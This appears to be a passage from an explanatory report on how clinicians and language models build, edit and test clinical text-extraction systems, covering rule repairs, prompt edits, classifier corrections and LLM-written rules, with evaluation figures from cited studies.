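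Each repair fixes the second sentence but causes an error in another. As with NegEx, a reader can predict these errors from the rules, but not how often each kind of sentence occurs. If a hospital's notes contain four lists of denied symptoms for every sentence like the second, the five-word limit will introduce errors in four sentences for each one it fixes.

The hospital therefore needs a test set of sentences with known answers that nobody used when writing the repair. The set also has to be large enough to be likely to include sentences the repair breaks. If a repair breaks one sentence in 50, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of containing none of the broken ones (0.98⁵⁰). With 150 sentences, the chance falls to about 5%.

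Kovács, Verdha and Recski (2026) show in *RuleChef* how much it can matter to check revisions on separate text. In their system, a language model writes search patterns, examines their mistakes and revises them. They tested it on finding personal information in court decisions. For dates, quantities and codes, the first draft had an F1 of 74.2. Revision without a check on separate text lowered it to 63.2. When the system accepted only revisions that passed such a check, F1 reached 83.5. Each score comes from a single run, and runs can vary by about three points, but these differences are much larger.

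Kern's rule engine also needed a repair. Its output differed from the answer key on more than half of the cases written by one language model, because it recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". Kern found the cause and added the second term. But the final evaluation reused the cases in which the problem was found, so the perfect score doesn't show how well the repaired rules would work on new cases. Kern also treats the two terms as identical, although a small minority of pancreatic cancers are neuroendocrine tumours, a different disease. The repaired rule could wrongly accept a patient with a neuroendocrine tumour if the note said only "pancreatic cancer".

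### Prompts that anyone can edit

A clinician can change a language model's prompt in plain English. Adding "If the patient denies a symptom, record it as absent" would probably work for most notes. But nobody can tell from that instruction whether the model will also record pain as absent when a note says "and has noticed pain in the right".

*Initial Investigation of LLM-Assisted Development of Rule-Based Clinical NLP System* (Shi and Bucher, 2025) gives examples of prompts having unexpected effects. The researchers asked two language models to pick out sentences that might help identify an infection after surgery. The prompt included a manual on diagnosing these infections, and the models tended to follow it over the instruction to collect anything useful, so they missed clues such as "perforated intestine". After the researchers added an instruction about risk factors, the models also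 collected mentions of chemotherapy and diabetes. These counted as errors against the human annotations, though the researchers thought them useful.

One model also gave opposite verdicts on the same sentence, which described a patient in "moderate distress". One output listed the distress as a possible symptom, while another described the sentence as containing nothing specific enough to help. The researchers ran each sentence five times and took the majority verdict. A hospital that edits a prompt may likewise have to run its test set several times to separate the effect of the edit from random variation.

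Changing the required output can also have side effects. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Extract Physiology Index Values* (2026) found that models reading coronary angiography reports needed constrained generation to return values in the right format, but that the constraint generally made extraction worse, especially recall. Clinicians can help design a schema, as those in Bern did for mammography, but someone still has to measure how it affects the model's output.

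### Teaching a model through corrections

A trained classifier's answers depend on numerical weights, so it has no line of text about "denies" that a clinician could edit. It uses the same weights for different sentences. A simple classifier might add up the weights of the words in a sentence and report a lump if the total is high enough.

Suppose a clinician corrects the classifier's answer for "Patient denies a lump in the left breast" from present to absent. A basic training step might subtract 0.1 from the weight of each of the eight words, which lowers the sentence's score for "present" by 0.8. It also lowers the score for "Patient has a lump in the left breast" by 0.7, because the two sentences share seven words. With more examples, the classifier can learn to tell the sentences apart by "denies" and "has". A neural network can also use word order, but a correction still changes weights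 it uses for other sentences.

Fang and colleagues' software detected negation with a neural model, which failed on "Known history of autoimmune disease except prior thyroiditis" until they added a full stop. The model had no rule about full stops for them to correct. They suspected that it had learned from complete sentences, and proposed either adding full stops automatically or retraining it on text with some of the punctuation removed.

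*An Interactive Tool for Natural Language Processing on Clinical Text* (Trivedi, Hwa and colleagues, 2017) describes an early tool that let clinicians revise a word-based classifier. The classifier answered 14 yes-or-no questions about colonoscopy reports, such as whether a report discussed a biopsy, and the tool highlighted the words that most influenced each answer. Users could correct an answer, mark the words that supported it, or label every report that contained a particular phrase. The tool warned them about contradictory corrections, retrained the classifier and showed which answers had changed.

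Five clinicians tried the tool on 280 reports, starting with a classifier trained on 30 reports. They found it easy to use, but said they were used to thinking in rules. They were unsure how to label a phrase that usually, but not always, indicated a biopsy. When the classifier relied on an irrelevant phrase, they could not tell it to ignore that phrase. The tool displayed the weights of influential words, but the clinicians could change those weights only by supplying more labels. They also asked for a way to test their revised classifier on separate reports.

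A later evaluation, *NLPReViz* (2018), measured how nine physicians' corrections affected two of the classifiers. For a question about the appendiceal orifice, the opening of the appendix, F1 improved by 13% to 30% and ended between 0.78 and 0.91. For biopsies, the corrections' effect on F1 ranged from a 1.5% drop to an 11.7% gain.

*Interactive NLP in Clinical Care* (2019) describes a successor that looks for incidental findings, such as a lung nodule in a scan taken after a car crash. Fifteen physicians used it for an hour each. They could mark findings the software had missed and remove false alarms. On separate test reports, average F1 for identifying reports with a finding rose from 0.31 to 0.75, and recall rose from 0.19 to 0.72. The software still found only 48% of the individual sentences that described findings.

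The starting classifiers were trained on only six patients, so almost any accurate labels would have helped. For some patients, the physicians labelled the reports without seeing the software's predictions, and those labels were about as accurate as the rest. Seeing predictions saved them about 14 seconds per patient. The study is good evidence that physicians can improve a classifier without help from programmers, but they did so mainly by labelling examples, which would also work with an opaque model.

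This approach can turn missed errors into training data. If a physician read a report and left a prediction unchanged, the software counted it as correct. If reviewers fix 60 of 100 errors, as in the earlier example of the 1,000-field form, the model is then trained on the other 40 as if they were correct. Those 40 are likely to be the most plausible-looking errors, so automation bias during review could make the retrained model harder to check.

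### Rules that language models write

Readable rules avoid some of these problems but take a lot of work to write. *Use of a Novel Natural Language Processing Utility to Extract Structured Data*, by the developers of the rule-based research tool NoteLP, nevertheless defends rules as simple and easy to audit. In several recent systems, a language model writes the rules, which then run without it.

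Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) tested this on patient notes in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*. Their system looks for values such as creatinine, a measure of kidney function.

1. It gives a language model a sample of notes with the correct values.
2. The model writes one rule, such as a pattern that finds the number after "creatinine".
3. The system tests the rule on all the training notes and gives it a confidence score.
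4. It gives more weight to the notes that the rules got wrong, then asks for another rule. It repeats this for up to ten rounds.

The confidence score is approximately

α = ½ ln(*p*/*q*)

where *p* is the total weight of the notes for which the rule returns the right value, and *q* is the total for those where it returns a wrong one. A rule with nine times as much weight on right answers gets a score of 1.10, and a rule with three times as much gets 0.55. If rules disagree about a note, the system adds up the scores behind each value and chooses the highest total. Two rules that score 0.55 and agree can therefore tie with one that scores 1.10.

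On 1,120 values of ten common kinds, the rules had a precision of 96.1% and a recall of 91.4%, for an F1 of 93.7. Rules that the researchers built with a much stronger model reached an F1 of 95.3. A small set of written rules can evidently do well on values with predictable wording. Kumar and colleagues caution that this is not a validated clinical system, and no clinician reviewed the rules. The rules are Python code or regular expressions, which most clinicians couldn't read without help. A clinician who could read them would have to repair early rules carefully, because the model wrote later ones partly to make up for the early rules' mistakes.

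Kovács and colleagues tried correcting their system without writing code. They read the rules it had learned and criticized three of them in one sentence each. One criticism was that numbers such as "1432/03" are case numbers, not quantities. The language model then revised the rules in 92 seconds.

| Type of information | Feedback given | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Yes | 5.7 | 35.6 |
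| Codes | Yes | 45.4 | 48.8 |
| People's names | Yes | 53.4 | 54.0 |
| Dates | No | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| Demographic details | No | 40.4 | 37.7 |

A nurse could write that kind of criticism, and the result is still a rule that someone can inspect. But the system's developers wrote it here, and the texts were court decisions. The revision also made the system worse at finding demographic details, which nobody had criticised, and a reviewer who checked only the quantities would have missed that.

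Language models can also help with smaller tasks, such as suggesting keywords for a rule-based system. Shi and Bucher tried this with an existing system that detects infections after surgery. The suggested keywords covered every test sentence that the original rules matched, but some were far too broad, such as "thickening" and "enhancement". The researchers didn't measure the keywords' precision and judged them still far from the hand-tuned list.

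*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) describes a stricter procedure for turning clinical guidelines into rules. The researchers wrote the code with help from the language models GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. They then checked its structure, tested it on examples from the guideline, reviewed it by hand and made no further changes before the evaluation. A hospital could follow the same steps with its own clinicians as reviewers, but none of these studies measured how many bad rules clinicians would catch.

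### Time, skill and growing rule sets

Clinicians have little time to write or review rules. *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems* (Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could write a first draft of the rules. The researchers compared the drafts with 41 rules that senior clinicians had written to sort COVID-19 patients by risk. The models' rule sets contained between 3 and 94 rules. When applied to 3,277 sets of patient data, they agreed with the clinicians' rules 32% to 82% of the time on average, depending on the model and prompt.

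Even the best draft would have given nearly one in five cases a different risk level. The researchers suggest that such drafts could still save clinicians time, but they didn't measure this. A clinician might need longer to find the faults in 94 unfamiliar rules than to write 41 new ones.

Rules also become harder to follow as they accumulate, because each new rule can interact with the existing ones. A set of 41 rules contains 820 pairs that might conflict. The nursing schema with 193 types of observation would need up to 1,930 rules if each type had ten. A clinician is unlikely to read them all but could still look up the few that produced a particular error.

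Software can shorten a rule set, but fewer rules aren't always easier to understand. Kovács and colleagues' system can merge and remove rules as it revises them. In one run it ended with nine rules, compared with 36 in a version without this step. The nine-rule version's F1 was about two points lower for dates, quantities and codes, and about three points higher for other types of information. When Kumar and colleagues ran the same system on bank customers' questions, it usually replaced its early rules with one broad pattern per category. A long pattern with dozens of alternatives counts as a single rule, but it may be harder to check than ten short ones.

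Omissions are harder to trace to a rule than false alarms. If software wrongly reports a lump, it can show the reviewer which rule matched, but if it misses a lump, no rule matched, and someone has to decide whether to widen an existing rule or write a new one. Kovács and colleagues' system can pass missed items to the language model, which proposes a rule to cover them. The reviewer then only has to mark the missed text, provided the interface shows the whole note and accepts additions. The incidental findings tool did both, but the one at Mount Sinai showed the whole note without accepting additions.
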